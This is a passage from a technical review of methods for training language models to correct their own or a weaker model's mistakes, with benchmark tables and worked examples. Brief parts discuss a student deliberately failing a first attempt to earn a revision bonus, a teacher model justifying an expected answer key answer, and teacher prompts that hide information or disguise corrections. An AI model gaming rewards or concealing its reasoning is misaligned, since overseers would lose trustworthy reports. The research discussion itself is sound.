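| Qwen3-30B, with long reasoning | 50.8% | 76.8% | 76.4% | 65.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50.7% | 78.3% | 90.7% | 77.0% |
| o3 | 64.3% | 82.7% | 91.0% | 83.7% |

GPT-4's average is lower than the earlier 52.9% because these figures come from a single prompt containing the whole solution. The two Qwen3 models are the same size, so the difference between them suggests that training for long reasoning helps, although not on arithmetic. Even o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, missed the first mistake in more than a third of the word-sorting solutions.

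Reasoning models also recover from many errors in their own text. Von Recum and colleagues took correct reasoning by nine open models, changed it partway through and let each model continue. The changes included false facts, faulty steps and random characters. In most conditions, the models still solved nearly all problems in at least five of eight attempts. Recovery was harder after early changes and for smaller models. Irrelevant or misleading text could more than triple the length of the reasoning.

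Phrases such as "let me check" often came before the model recovered from a mistake. When the researchers had another model paraphrase the reasoning without changing its content, these phrases became rarer and accuracy fell. A developer who tidies up correction records before training could therefore remove some of what makes them useful.

The experiment used only problems that all nine models had already solved, and another model wrote the false facts and faulty steps. Models may be worse at recovering from mistakes caused by their own lack of knowledge. Wu and colleagues found that models were much worse at recovering from real errors than from injected ones, though the models they tested were much smaller.

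Tsui's results are consistent with those of von Recum and colleagues. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, and a 70-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning corrected planted maths errors slightly more often in its own replies than in a user's message.

Even an exact description of every fault does not guarantee a successful revision. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, gave 19 models writing tasks with rules that software can check, such as an exact word count and a list of required phrases. After each draft, a program reported all the remaining violations, and the model had up to eight revisions to fix them. The average success rate across three kinds of rule was:

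| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 17.4% |

The quality of the first drafts did not fully explain the differences. When Llama 3.1 8B and three other small models revised identical drafts, Llama's success rate was 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points higher than theirs. In most failed runs, the model repeated an earlier draft exactly at least once. Deleting the earlier drafts and feedback from the prompt made two small models much more likely to produce a new draft, but raised their final success rates by only 10.8 and 5.0 points.

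Kamoi and colleagues concluded that models can revise well when the feedback is reliable. In the new test, this clearly holds for the two best models but much less so for small open models, which are often the students in published experiments. The test's tasks measure rule-following, not reasoning. An earlier study cited by Jiang and colleagues found that, on questions with definite answers, models could keep giving wrong answers even after receiving critiques written with access to the correct ones.

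Reasoning models may still change right answers to wrong ones when a prompt asks them to revise. The BIG-Bench Mistake, blind-spot and altered-reasoning tests mostly measure what happens after an error, so they provide little evidence about this risk. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that small models, including reasoning models, were less accurate when their self-correction went beyond a certain length.

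### Prompted revisions as training data

Revision can improve a model's accuracy and still produce poor training data. The table shows two hypothetical models that each answer 1,000 questions and then revise their answers. The weaker model corrects 20% of its wrong answers and changes 10% of its right answers to wrong ones. The stronger model corrects 50% of its wrong answers and changes 2% of its right answers to wrong ones.

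| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right first answers | 700 | 950 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 60 | 25 |
| Right answers spoiled | 70 | 19 |
| Right answers after revision | 690 | 956 |
| Repairs as a share of repaired and spoiled answers | 46% | 57% |

The stronger model's accuracy rises slightly, but 19 of these 44 revisions would train it to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Revisions that replace one wrong answer with another would make the data even worse. Keeping the unchanged answers would not fix this, because in some of them the model would be approving a mistake.

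For reasoning problems, unchecked prompted revisions are a poor substitute for human corrections. At best, they can teach a model to make on its own the corrections it can already make when asked. Tsui's results on real mistakes suggest that these corrections may fix only a small share of a model's errors, at least if it doesn't use long reasoning.

Revisions are more useful when the faults are easy to recognize, as with tone, missing items or harmful content. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, a model revised its own harmful responses. If a vague first prompt leads to a poor answer and feedback leads to a better one, the comparison is an unfair test of self-correction, but the developer can still train on the better answer.

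Developers can also legitimately use an answer key to select training records, although using one made the early test results misleading. The finished model will have no key, but they often have questions with known answers while training it. For the weaker model in the table, they would keep the 60 repaired answers and discard the 70 spoiled ones.

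## Having a stronger model correct a weaker one

If a stronger model writes the corrections, the weaker model can learn from mistakes it could not have fixed itself. The stronger model does everything the human expert would do, from finding the mistake to writing the continuation.

### Written corrections from GPT-4

An, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner*, used GPT-4 as the teacher:

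1. Several models, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 itself, solve problems with known answers.
2. Software keeps the solutions with a wrong final answer.
3. GPT-4 receives a problem and a wrong solution, along with four examples of good corrections. It names the wrong step, explains the mistake and rewrites the solution from that step on.
4. Software discards the correction if its final answer doesn't match the answer key.

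*Can LLMs Learn From Mistakes?* (An, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the study, gives an example about overtime pay. A worker earns $18 an hour, rising to 1.5 times that rate after eight hours in a day, and works ten hours a day for five days. The model correctly calculated one day's pay as $198 but gave that as the total for all five days. GPT-4 identified the incorrect step, explained that it covered only one day, and continued to the correct total of $990.

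Before producing the data at scale, the researchers graded 50 of GPT-4's corrections of Llama 2's solutions to grade-school problems. They rated 35 as excellent, meaning GPT-4 found the wrong step, explained it reasonably and continued smoothly from the steps before it. Another 11 were good, with small breaks in continuity. The other four were poor, because GPT-4 missed the wrong step or explained it unreasonably. With a sample of 50, the true share of poor corrections could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%, and it may be higher on harder problems.

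The final data contained 12,523 corrections for grade-school maths, 6,306 for competition maths and 7,241 for common-sense questions. People would need about 1,040 hours to write the grade-school corrections at five minutes each, the time assumed earlier for the tank problem. At $31 an hour, that would cost about $32,000.

The researchers fine-tuned each student on ordinary worked solutions, with and without the corrections.

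| Student | Grade-school maths | Competition maths | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, a form of LoRA | 81.4% → 83.5% | 23.6% → 25.0% | 84.2% → 85.3% |
| Llama 2 13B, all weights | 63.6% → 67.0% | 14.0% → 16.5% | 80.1% → 82.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, all weights | 55.0% → 57.1% | 10.1% → 11.6% | 76.9% → 79.0% |

The gains are small but consistent. Some of the improvement could come from having more data, so An and colleagues also compared training sets with the same number of tokens. On grade-school maths, the corrections still added 1.4 points for the 70-billion-parameter student and 1.5 for the 13-billion one. When they removed the explanations and kept only the corrected solutions, accuracy fell by 0.8 to 2.2 points for three students on all three tasks.

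The students solved more test problems, but they solved each one in a single pass and wrote no corrections, so these tests do not show whether they learned to recover from mistakes. Many of the mistakes in the training data also came from other models, which makes them off-policy for the students.

### Taking over partway

To write corrections for the situations a student really gets into, the teacher has to start from the student's own work. Lauffer and colleagues do this with agents that fix software bugs over dozens of turns. In each turn, the agent writes some reasoning and takes one action, such as reading a file or running a test. The researchers call their records on-policy expert corrections and produce them as follows:

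1. Software picks a random turn between 0 and 30.
2. The student works on the bug until that turn.
3. The teacher takes over and works to the end. It receives the full history in its own format, with no sign that another model wrote it.
4. Software tests the resulting code and discards the run if any test fails.
5. The student trains on the teacher's turns, with its own turns masked.

Because the switch from student to teacher is random, nobody has to find the student's mistake, but the switch may come before the student has made one. The original DAgger algorithm collects one expert action for each state, and a single action is hard to test in isolation. A complete run, by contrast, ends in code that software can test. But the teacher's actions determine every state after the switch, so DAgger's theoretical guarantee no longer applies.

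The students were the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, already trained on complete runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude also taught the larger student, and an open 32-billion-parameter model taught the smaller one. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, training on the new records raised the smaller student's score by 14% and the larger one's by 13%, in relative terms, over plain imitation of complete teacher runs.

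The larger student did best when trained on a mix of the two kinds of data. With 961 takeover runs and 961 complete teacher runs, it solved 39.0% of the problems, 23 more problems than with 2,000 complete runs alone. Adding about 1,000 more complete runs to the mix raised its score to 40.0%, compared with 36.0% for 3,000 complete runs alone.

Later takeovers seemed slightly more useful. With equal amounts of data, the score was 31.0% when the takeover came in turns 0 to 6 and 32.6% when it came in turns 16 to 30, a difference of only eight problems.

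SWE-bench Verified has known flaws, and its scores are useful here only for comparing small models trained and tested in the same way. The testing set-up alone can change a score by as much as the corrections did. Lauffer and colleagues measured 36.4% for an open 32-billion-parameter model whose developers had reported 40.2%.

### Labelling every turn

Li and colleagues stay closer to the original DAgger. At each turn, the teacher acts with probability β, and otherwise the student acts. Either way, the teacher writes the action it would take in that state, and the student trains on that action.

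The researchers start with β at 1 and lower it by 0.2 per round until it reaches 0.6. Over the five rounds, the student controls an average of 0%, 20%, 40%, 40% and 40% of the turns. Having the teacher take most of the turns keeps a weak student's runs from failing early, but the training never covers the states the student reaches when it works alone.

This method needs far more labels than people could supply cheaply. Each round has 512 runs, and the students' own runs usually end within about 40 turns, so five rounds could require around 100,000 labels. Even at an optimistic one minute per label, a person would need about 1,700 hours, which would cost about $180,000 at $105 an hour. Li and colleagues instead used an open 30-billion-parameter model as the teacher and did all the training and data collection on four graphics processors.

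They also tested a version in which the student works alone for up to 40 turns and the teacher then finishes the run. This resembles Lauffer and colleagues' method, except that the teacher also labels the student's turns.

### Scoring each token

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the whole text, and the teacher calculates the probability of each token. Training then brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's.

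Let s be the text so far, a a possible next token, and p_S and p_T the probabilities that the student and teacher give it. The quantity to minimize is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(p_S ‖ p_T) = Σₐ p_S(a | s) [log p_S(a | s) − log p_T(a | s)],

averaged over the texts that the student writes. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. It is called "reverse" because it weights each token by the student's probability, whereas imitation of the teacher's text weights it by the teacher's. In practice, the software can use only the token that the student wrote and give it the score

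log p_T(a | s) − log p_S(a | s).

Training makes high-scoring tokens more likely and low-scoring tokens less likely. Suppose the student in the tank problem has written "240 − 126" and then adds two tokens, "=" and "124". The probabilities are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| = | 0.95 | 0.98 | +0.03 |
| 124 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −3.40 |

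The equals sign gets a score near zero because both models expected it. The wrong number gets a strongly negative one, so the method locates the mistake without a critique or an answer key. If 114 is the only alternative at the second position, the student gives it a probability of 0.40 and the teacher 0.98. The divergence there is

0.60 × log(0.60 / 0.02) + 0.40 × log(0.40 / 0.98) ≈ 1.68.

If training raises the student's probability of 114 to 0.90, the divergence falls to about 0.08.

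The teacher never writes 114 in this process. The student can improve because it already writes the right number 40% of the time and gets a positive score of 0.90 when it does. If it almost never wrote that number, it would almost never get that score. A written correction, however, can show the student a step that it would hardly ever produce itself.

Li and colleagues compared the methods on the 466 SWE-bench Verified problems they could set up. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

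| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Imitation of complete teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Student and teacher alternate | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Alternating turns beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 points for one student and 3.6 for the other, or about 18 and 17 problems. Some of this could be chance, because the standard error of such a difference is roughly three points if the two scores are independent, but both students improved by a similar amount.

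Li and colleagues attribute the advantage of alternating turns over distillation partly to a better start. A weak student working alone often goes wrong early, and the teacher then scores a failed run. After about 3,000 training samples, the smaller student solved 20% of 100 problems with alternating turns and 13% with distillation.

The table's comparison with imitation is less even, because the imitation data contained only the 684 teacher runs that passed their tests. When the researchers matched the number of samples, the smaller student solved 26% of the 100 problems after training on alternating turns and at most 20% after imitation.

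### Correcting only the first mistake

A long continuation by a strong teacher may contain steps that a small student cannot reproduce. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, therefore limit the teacher to one step at a time:

1. The student attempts a task, using a code interpreter or a search engine.
2. The teacher receives the complete run and the true answer. If the student's answer is wrong, the teacher finds the earliest wrong step and writes a replacement.
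3. The student continues from the new step. If it goes wrong again, the teacher corrects another step, for up to five attempts.
4. If the student reaches the right answer, the corrected run becomes training data.

In a geometry problem, the student assigned an angle of 22.5° to the wrong corner of a triangle and calculated 135° for another corner that should also have been 22.5°. The teacher replaced that step, and the student then worked out the remaining angles and reached the correct answer of 45°.

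In the finished run, the teacher's step replaces the student's mistake. The teacher's prompt even includes the instruction "DON'T ACT LIKE YOU'RE CORRECTING A MISTAKE". The student can learn to take the right step in a context it mostly wrote itself, but it gets no practice recovering from a wrong step.

The main student was a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, and its teacher was the 72-billion-parameter version. These are the average scores on eight sets of maths and factual questions:

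| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Student, imitation of complete teacher runs | 43.0 |
| Student, fine-tuning on corrected runs | 46.1 |
| Student, corrected runs and then RL | 52.3 |
| Teacher, prompting only | 51.1 |

Corrections alone raised the score by 3.1 points over imitation. The student caught up with its teacher only after RL added another 6.2 points. The RL runs began just before the student's original mistake, so RL also benefited from the teacher's work in finding mistakes. More corrections did not replace RL, since doubling the corrected runs from 5,000 to 10,000 brought no clear benefit.

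Lyu and colleagues also compared their method with on-policy distillation on harder search tasks, using an 8-billion-parameter student. The student scored 30.5 with the full method and 24.2 with distillation. It scored 25.4 when trained on the corrected runs without RL, so most of the gap did not come from the corrections. The distillation run also used a different teacher.

The teacher's help took little computation. Most tasks that needed help needed only one correction, for which the teacher read and wrote an average of 811 tokens on maths tasks and 1,260 on search tasks.

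### Giving the teacher hidden information

A teacher that knows the true answer has an advantage over one that has to solve the problem. *Better Than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2025) builds its method, LEAP, around this advantage by giving the teacher information that the student doesn't have during training or afterwards.

The main test was ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The agent has to search for the mug, but the game's software records where it is. Correcting a mistake can be harder than doing the task. If the student has put the wrong object in the microwave, for instance, the teacher first has to tell it to take the object out. Giving the teacher the location of every object makes both the task and the correction easier, so even a weak teacher can give good advice.

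LEAP has the student play, then shows the teacher the failed games along with the hidden information. The teacher rewrites the student's reasoning and actions at the steps that need correction, and the student trains on the collected corrections before playing again. The prompt instructs the teacher to use the hidden information without revealing it. In one game, the student was opening drawers one after another to find two phones. The hidden information included the location of one of them, on a desk. Without revealing this, the teacher wrote that phones are often found on desks and that it would be more efficient to look there.

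The student was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and the teacher was GPT-4o. After an initial round of imitation, the student completed 65.7% of new games, the same share as GPT-4o without the hidden information. One round of corrections raised the student's score to 91.0%, and three rounds raised it to 91.8%. Choudhury and Sodhi explain that GPT-4o looks for objects where they usually are in internet text, whereas the student has learned where they tend to be in ALFWorld.

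Students did better when the teacher's corrections used some hidden information than when they used none or used it freely. The researchers wrote five versions of the teacher's prompt, ranging from no use of the hidden information to free use, and trained a student with each for one round. The student trained with the first version completed 73.1% of the games, the one with the middle version 91.0%, and the one with the last 5.2%. In one correction, the teacher wrote that the agent should go straight to a particular stove burner because the kettle was there, but a student that cannot see the kettle can only learn to guess where it is.

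Choudhury and Sodhi describe this trade-off with a bound,

student's average performance ≥ teacher's average performance − H × (ε + γ).

The teacher's performance here is measured with the hidden information, so it can be much higher than the same model's performance without it. H measures how hard it is to recover from a wrong action, much like u in the DAgger bound. The realizability gap, ε, measures how far the teacher's choices are from the best choices available to a student that sees only the history. γ is the average regret of the training procedure. More hidden information improves the teacher's performance but can widen the realizability gap.

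The advantage was smaller in other tests. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the student scored 61.8 and GPT-4o scored 58.4. On command-line tasks, the 8-billion-parameter student improved from 41.4% to 49.9%, far below GPT-4o's 71.3%. A 70-billion-parameter student reached 71.8%. The teacher saw the correct command in these tasks, but GPT-4o already did them well without help.

### Corrections as preference pairs

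A written correction also provides a preference label, because it pairs the student's step with a better one from the teacher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on such pairs by making the better step more likely relative to the worse one. Three of these studies found DPO less useful than training on the corrections themselves or on rewards.

In ALFWorld, one round of fine-tuning on the corrections raised the student's score from 65.7% to 91.0%, while one round of DPO raised it to 71.6% at best. On grade-school maths, An and colleagues' Mistral model scored 71.3% after fine-tuning with corrections, 69.1% after standard DPO, and 68.2% with neither. Lyu and colleagues gained little from adding DPO after fine-tuning, although RL with the same data brought a large improvement. They suggest that DPO needs several alternatives at each point, whereas their data had one correction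 for each mistake.

### When the teacher is wrong

GPT-4 was unreliable on the competition problems in the study by An and colleagues. The researchers' filter rejected 17,491 of the 30,000 ordinary worked solutions GPT-4 wrote for these problems, compared with 5,052 of 30,000 for grade-school problems. An answer key can remove failures of this kind, but it cannot detect a wrong step in a solution that reaches the correct answer, as the ProcessBench solutions showed.

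Lyu and colleagues argue that their method filters out bad corrections because the student has to succeed afterwards. But in one of their own examples, a questionable correction passed the filter. The question asked which award the performer of "Smoke on the Water" had earned, and the answer key listed the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame. The student found that members of Deep Purple had received an Ivor Novello Award and gave that as its answer. The teacher agreed that this was true, but rejected the answer and had the student search for the Hall of Fame instead. The student's new answer matched the key, so the run passed.

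The question is ambiguous, and the student had no good reason to choose the Hall of Fame. The teacher had the expected answer and produced a justification for it. The kettle example has the same problem, and checking the final answer cannot detect it.

Li and colleagues have even less protection against wrong labels. They remove runs that don't end in a valid code submission, but they don't require the code to pass its tests, and they don't check individual labels. The student is likely to learn any bad habits the teacher has.

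These comparisons show that a stronger model's corrections can improve on plain imitation. They don't show how much better or worse an expert's corrections would have been, because none of them includes a student trained on human-written corrections.

### Successful runs with bad habits

A run can also pass the tests and still make poor training data. Small models often get stuck repeating an action, such as reading the same files. If the bug is easy enough, the run may still end in working code. Lauffer and colleagues removed runs with the same action three times in a row or at least 20 file-reading commands in a row. They also tested leaving these runs in, and training the student on its own turns as well as the teacher's.

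| Training data | 7B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on takeover runs | 13.3% | 31.2% |
| Full method | 17% | 40.0% |
| Repetitive runs left in | 11% | 36.4% |
| Student's turns not masked | 17% | 31.8% |

The smaller student was scored on SWE-bench Lite, a different selection of problems. Repetitive runs made up only 8.5% of its training data, and all of them had passed their tests, but leaving them in made the student worse than it was before training. Training the larger student on its own turns erased almost the entire gain, even though all of those runs had also ended in working code.

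The filter catches only the kinds of repetition the researchers thought to look for. A person might notice other bad habits, such as an unnecessary search or a fix that works by accident, but reading thousands of runs would take a long time.

### Access to the teacher's probabilities

On-policy distillation requires the teacher's probability for each token that the student wrote. Li and colleagues point out that this rules out closed models such as GPT and Gemini, which do not give developers these probabilities. The teacher and student also usually have to come from the same model family, according to Lyu and colleagues, who therefore used a Qwen3 teacher for their Qwen3 student.

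The other methods need only the teacher's text, so a developer can use any model available through a paid service. They lose some detail because a written step shows only the teacher's choice, not the probabilities it assigned to the alternatives.

### When there is no stronger model

The developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to correct it. LEAP partly solves this problem by having a model with hidden information teach a copy of itself that lacks that information. In ALFWorld, Llama 3 taught itself this way and improved from 65.7% to 82.1% after one round and 91.8% after two, the same final score it reached with GPT-4o as the teacher.

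This worked because the hidden locations gave the teacher most of what it needed to correct the student. On WebShop, a student that taught itself also improved but did not reach GPT-4o's score. Choudhury and Sodhi conclude that in some environments only a strong teacher can turn the hidden information into good reasoning and actions.

The developer also needs a source for this information. A game can reveal the location of a mug, and a programming exercise may come with unit tests. Choudhury and Sodhi also suggest extracting the information from human demonstrations or having people mark the intermediate goals in a conversation, which they say is easier than collecting full demonstrations. With either of these human sources, the developer is again paying for human labels, though they cost less than written corrections.

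Lauffer and colleagues also propose replacing the stronger teacher with human experts, a model given hints, or a model given more computing time, for instance to make many attempts and choose the best. They did not test any of these.

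## Training a model on its own corrections when answers can be checked

A developer without a stronger model can let the student write the corrections and use a checker to decide which ones to keep. A checker is a procedure outside the model that tests an output, for example by comparing it with an answer key or running a unit test. For the tank problem, it would compare the student's final answer with 150. The student tries a problem, revises its answer or starts again, and trains on whatever the checker accepts. The checker only accepts or rejects answers, but software can do this millions of times very cheaply.

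### STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used this idea to teach GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to reason before answering:

1. The model reads a few worked examples, then writes its reasoning and an answer for each training question.
2. Software keeps the reasoning that ends in the right answer.
3. If the model got a question wrong, the software adds the right answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model tries again.
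4. If the new reasoning ends in the right answer, the software keeps it but removes the hint.
5. The researchers fine-tune the original model on everything they have kept, then return to step 1 with the result.

"STaR: Bootstrapping Reasoning With Reasoning" trained GPT-J on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, starting with ten worked examples and 9,741 questions with known answers. When the model answered a question wrongly, it got the correct answer as a hint and wrote new reasoning to train on. GPT-J reached 72.5%, compared with 68.8% without the hints and 60.0% after ordinary training on the answers alone. A version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger scored 73.0%. On grade-school maths, GPT-J scored only 10.7%, though this was nearly twice the 5.8% it reached after training on answers alone.

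STaR's records are not error-correction data, because the failed attempts never enter training.

### Why imitating successful corrections failed

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, adapted STaR to revision. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, answer competition problems from the MATH dataset. They then prompted it again, saying that there might be an error and asking for a corrected solution. This second prompt was the same for right and wrong answers, so it didn't reveal whether the first answer needed changing.

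The researchers built two kinds of training data. For STaR, they kept cases where the model had corrected its own wrong answer. For Pair-SFT, they paired wrong answers with right answers to the same problem. They also tried adding examples where both attempts were right. The last two columns give shares of all test problems.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
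|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

In the basic STaR data, the second attempt always replaced a wrong answer, so the student had no examples of keeping a correct one. Adding such examples made the student change fewer correct answers to wrong ones, but it also fixed fewer mistakes.

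Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. One is a distribution mismatch, a form of covariate shift. The training data contain the original model's mistakes, but the student makes different mistakes as training changes its first attempts. During Pair-SFT, the student became better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's answers but worse at correcting its own. Wu and colleagues' student models likewise failed on real errors after training on injected ones.

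The other cause is behaviour collapse, in which the student gives its best first answer and then changes little or nothing. After fine-tuning, the models often returned their first answer unedited. On-policy data does not solve this problem. When the researchers used ordinary RL to reward a correct second attempt, both attempts improved but the gap between them did not grow. On the training problems, a student can earn the same reward by answering correctly at once and repeating the answer as by learning to revise, but only learning to revise helps when its first answer to a new problem is wrong.

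### The two stages of SCoRe

The researchers' solution, SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), has two stages. Lyu and colleagues use the same acronym for their student-centred distillation, but in their method a stronger model writes the corrections.

In the first stage, the checker rewards only the second attempt, and a penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. If r₂ is 1 for a right second answer and 0 for a wrong one, the quantity to maximize is the average of

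r₂ − β D(p_S ‖ p_O).

Here D is the KL divergence between the student's and the original model's probabilities on the first attempt, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes it hard for the student to raise its reward by giving a better first answer, so it has to learn to improve on that answer when it revises.

In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards, and the second also gets a bonus:

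bonus = α(r₂ − r₁).

The researchers set α to 10. A weaker penalty keeps both attempts from moving too far from the original model. Suppose the student first answers 160 litres to the tank problem and then corrects this to 150. Then r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 1, so the bonus is 10 × (1 − 0) = 10 and the second attempt earns 1 + 10 = 11. The table shows all four possibilities without the penalty.

| First answer, second answer | Reward for the first attempt | Bonus | Reward for the second attempt |
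|---|---|---|---|
| 160, then 150 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| 150, then 150 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 160, then 160 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 150, then 160 | 1 | −10 | −10 |

The bonus raises the score difference between a right and a wrong second answer from one point to 11, whatever the first answer was. This gives revision much more weight in training.

SCoRe doesn't reward a student for failing the first attempt on purpose, because it credits each attempt only with its own reward. A mistake followed by a correction earns 11 points in total, while two right answers earn only two, but the bonus goes entirely to the second attempt. The first attempt loses a point if the mistake is deliberate and gets no share of the bonus.

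### What the gains measure

Kumar and colleagues report gains of 15.6 percentage points on MATH and 9.1 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. These are gains in the gap between first-attempt and second-attempt accuracy, not in accuracy itself. They trained Gemini 1.5 Flash for MATH and Gemini 1.0 Pro for programming, using a different set of exercises, MBPP, to train the programming model.

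| | MATH, original | MATH, SCoRe | HumanEval, original | HumanEval, SCoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 52.6% | 60.0% | 53.7% | 52.4% |
| Second attempt | 41.4% | 64.4% | 56.7% | 64.6% |
| Gap | −11.2 | +4.4 | +3.0 | +12.2 |
| Wrong to right | 4.6% | 5.8% | 7.9% | 15.2% |
| Right to wrong | 15.8% | 1.4% | 4.9% | 3.0% |

The HumanEval figures in the table are rounded, which is why subtracting them gives 9.2 points. On MATH, 14.4 of the 15.6 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers, so SCoRe mostly taught this student when to leave its answer alone. On HumanEval, most of the gain came from correcting more wrong answers.

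Revision made the original model worse on MATH, so its first answers are the better baseline. SCoRe's final accuracy was 64.4%, which is 11.8 points above the original model's first-attempt accuracy, and 7.4 of those points came from better first attempts. RL on single attempts, with no revision, reached 61.8%. SCoRe's advantage over that is 2.6 points, or 13 of the 500 test problems.

The final score fell to 61.4% without the first stage, to 62.6% without the bonus, and to 58.4% when STaR's method replaced RL in the second stage. The last drop was the largest, which suggests that training on the student's current mistakes mattered more than the exact reward.

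Another test by Kumar and colleagues supports this explanation. They had their programming models repair faulty programs written by PaLM 2, an older Google model. The model trained with Pair-SFT fixed 59.8% of them, and the one trained with SCoRe fixed 60.6%. When the models revised their own programs, however, accuracy fell by 1.8 points with Pair-SFT and rose by 12.2 points with SCoRe.

The student trained with SCoRe also gained more from extra computing when some of it went to revision. With 32 solutions per maths problem, choosing the most common answer raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Writing 16 solutions, revising each once and then choosing the most common answer raised it by 10.5. The researchers had trained the student on a single revision, and further rounds helped only slightly.

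### Correcting single steps

SCoRe's student rewrites the whole solution. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) instead describes training a student to correct a wrong step right after writing it. The first stage uses DPO on pairs of right and wrong next steps. In the second stage, the wrong step stays in the context. For the tank problem, the context would include "240 − 126 = 124", and the student would learn to prefer a continuation that flags the error and gives 114 over one that continues with 124.

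These records closely resemble the tank record, but the mistakes are not on-policy. The researchers call the method reinforcement learning, but they built its 8,416 second-stage pairs from an existing dataset, so all seven students trained on the same mistakes rather than their own.

The student models had 7 to 14 billion parameters. On average, the full method raised accuracy by 1.11 points on MATH and 0.69 on grade-school problems. The first stage alone raised it by 0.90 and 0.31, so training on corrections added only about 0.2 and 0.4 points. It added more on 272 undergraduate science problems, where the average gain was 1.3 points after the first stage and 3.8 with the full method.

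More frequent corrections did not bring higher accuracy. The researchers compared their method with two earlier ones using Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 50.4% on MATH before training. Models trained with the earlier methods flagged 50% and 55% of wrong steps and scored 48.5% and 48.7%, while the model trained with the new method flagged 33% and scored 51.0%. They suggest that the models trained with the earlier methods had learned to follow a correction template even when nothing was wrong.

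### Self-correction in DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that self-correction can appear without any prompt to revise or any bonus for doing so. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying RL directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. It prompted the model to give its reasoning and then an answer. It used rules to reward right answers and the correct format, without assessing the reasoning.

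The model writes 16 outputs for each question. If rᵢ is the reward of output i, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If four of the 16 outputs are right and all follow the format, each right one gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Suppose one output for the tank problem contains the mistake "240 − 126 = 124", followed by the word "Wait", a corrected subtraction and the right answer, 150. It gets the same 1.73 as an output without mistakes, while an output that uses 124 in its remaining steps and ends with 160 gets −0.58.

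The advantage applies to the whole output, with no loss mask to exclude the wrong step, so training can make the mistake more likely along with its correction.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its outputs grew longer, and it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often. In one algebra solution it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and then went back over its steps. Neither the frequency of "wait" nor the rise in accuracy measures how many mistakes the model corrected. Longer reasoning can also raise accuracy in other ways, such as by letting the model try several methods.

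The training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 outputs each, or about 5.3 million outputs. Checking them by hand at one minute per verdict and $31 an hour would have cost about $2.75 million, and a minute is too short for outputs that could run to tens of thousands of tokens.

R1-Zero provides better evidence about RL than the finished R1 does, because before R1's RL training, DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples that the company had selected and rewritten to include reflection and checking. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the vivid style of R1's reasoning mainly to "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics".

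### How much the base model already knew

RL can reinforce a correction only if the model sometimes writes one. Researchers therefore disagree about whether R1-Zero learned to correct itself during RL or started using an ability it already had.

DeepSeek's description of the pretraining data supports the second view. The company used web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add model-written text, but some of the pages contained many answers by OpenAI models. The data also included much worked reasoning, which, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions from which RL could select. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study of the model's reasoning, adds that the sources of the reasoning data used for RL are unknown.

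The base model already solved 15.6% of AIME problems, so RL had successful outputs to reinforce from the start. This suggests that RL strengthened an existing ability rather than creating a new one. But the ability was of little practical use before RL, and RL made it useful without human-written corrections.

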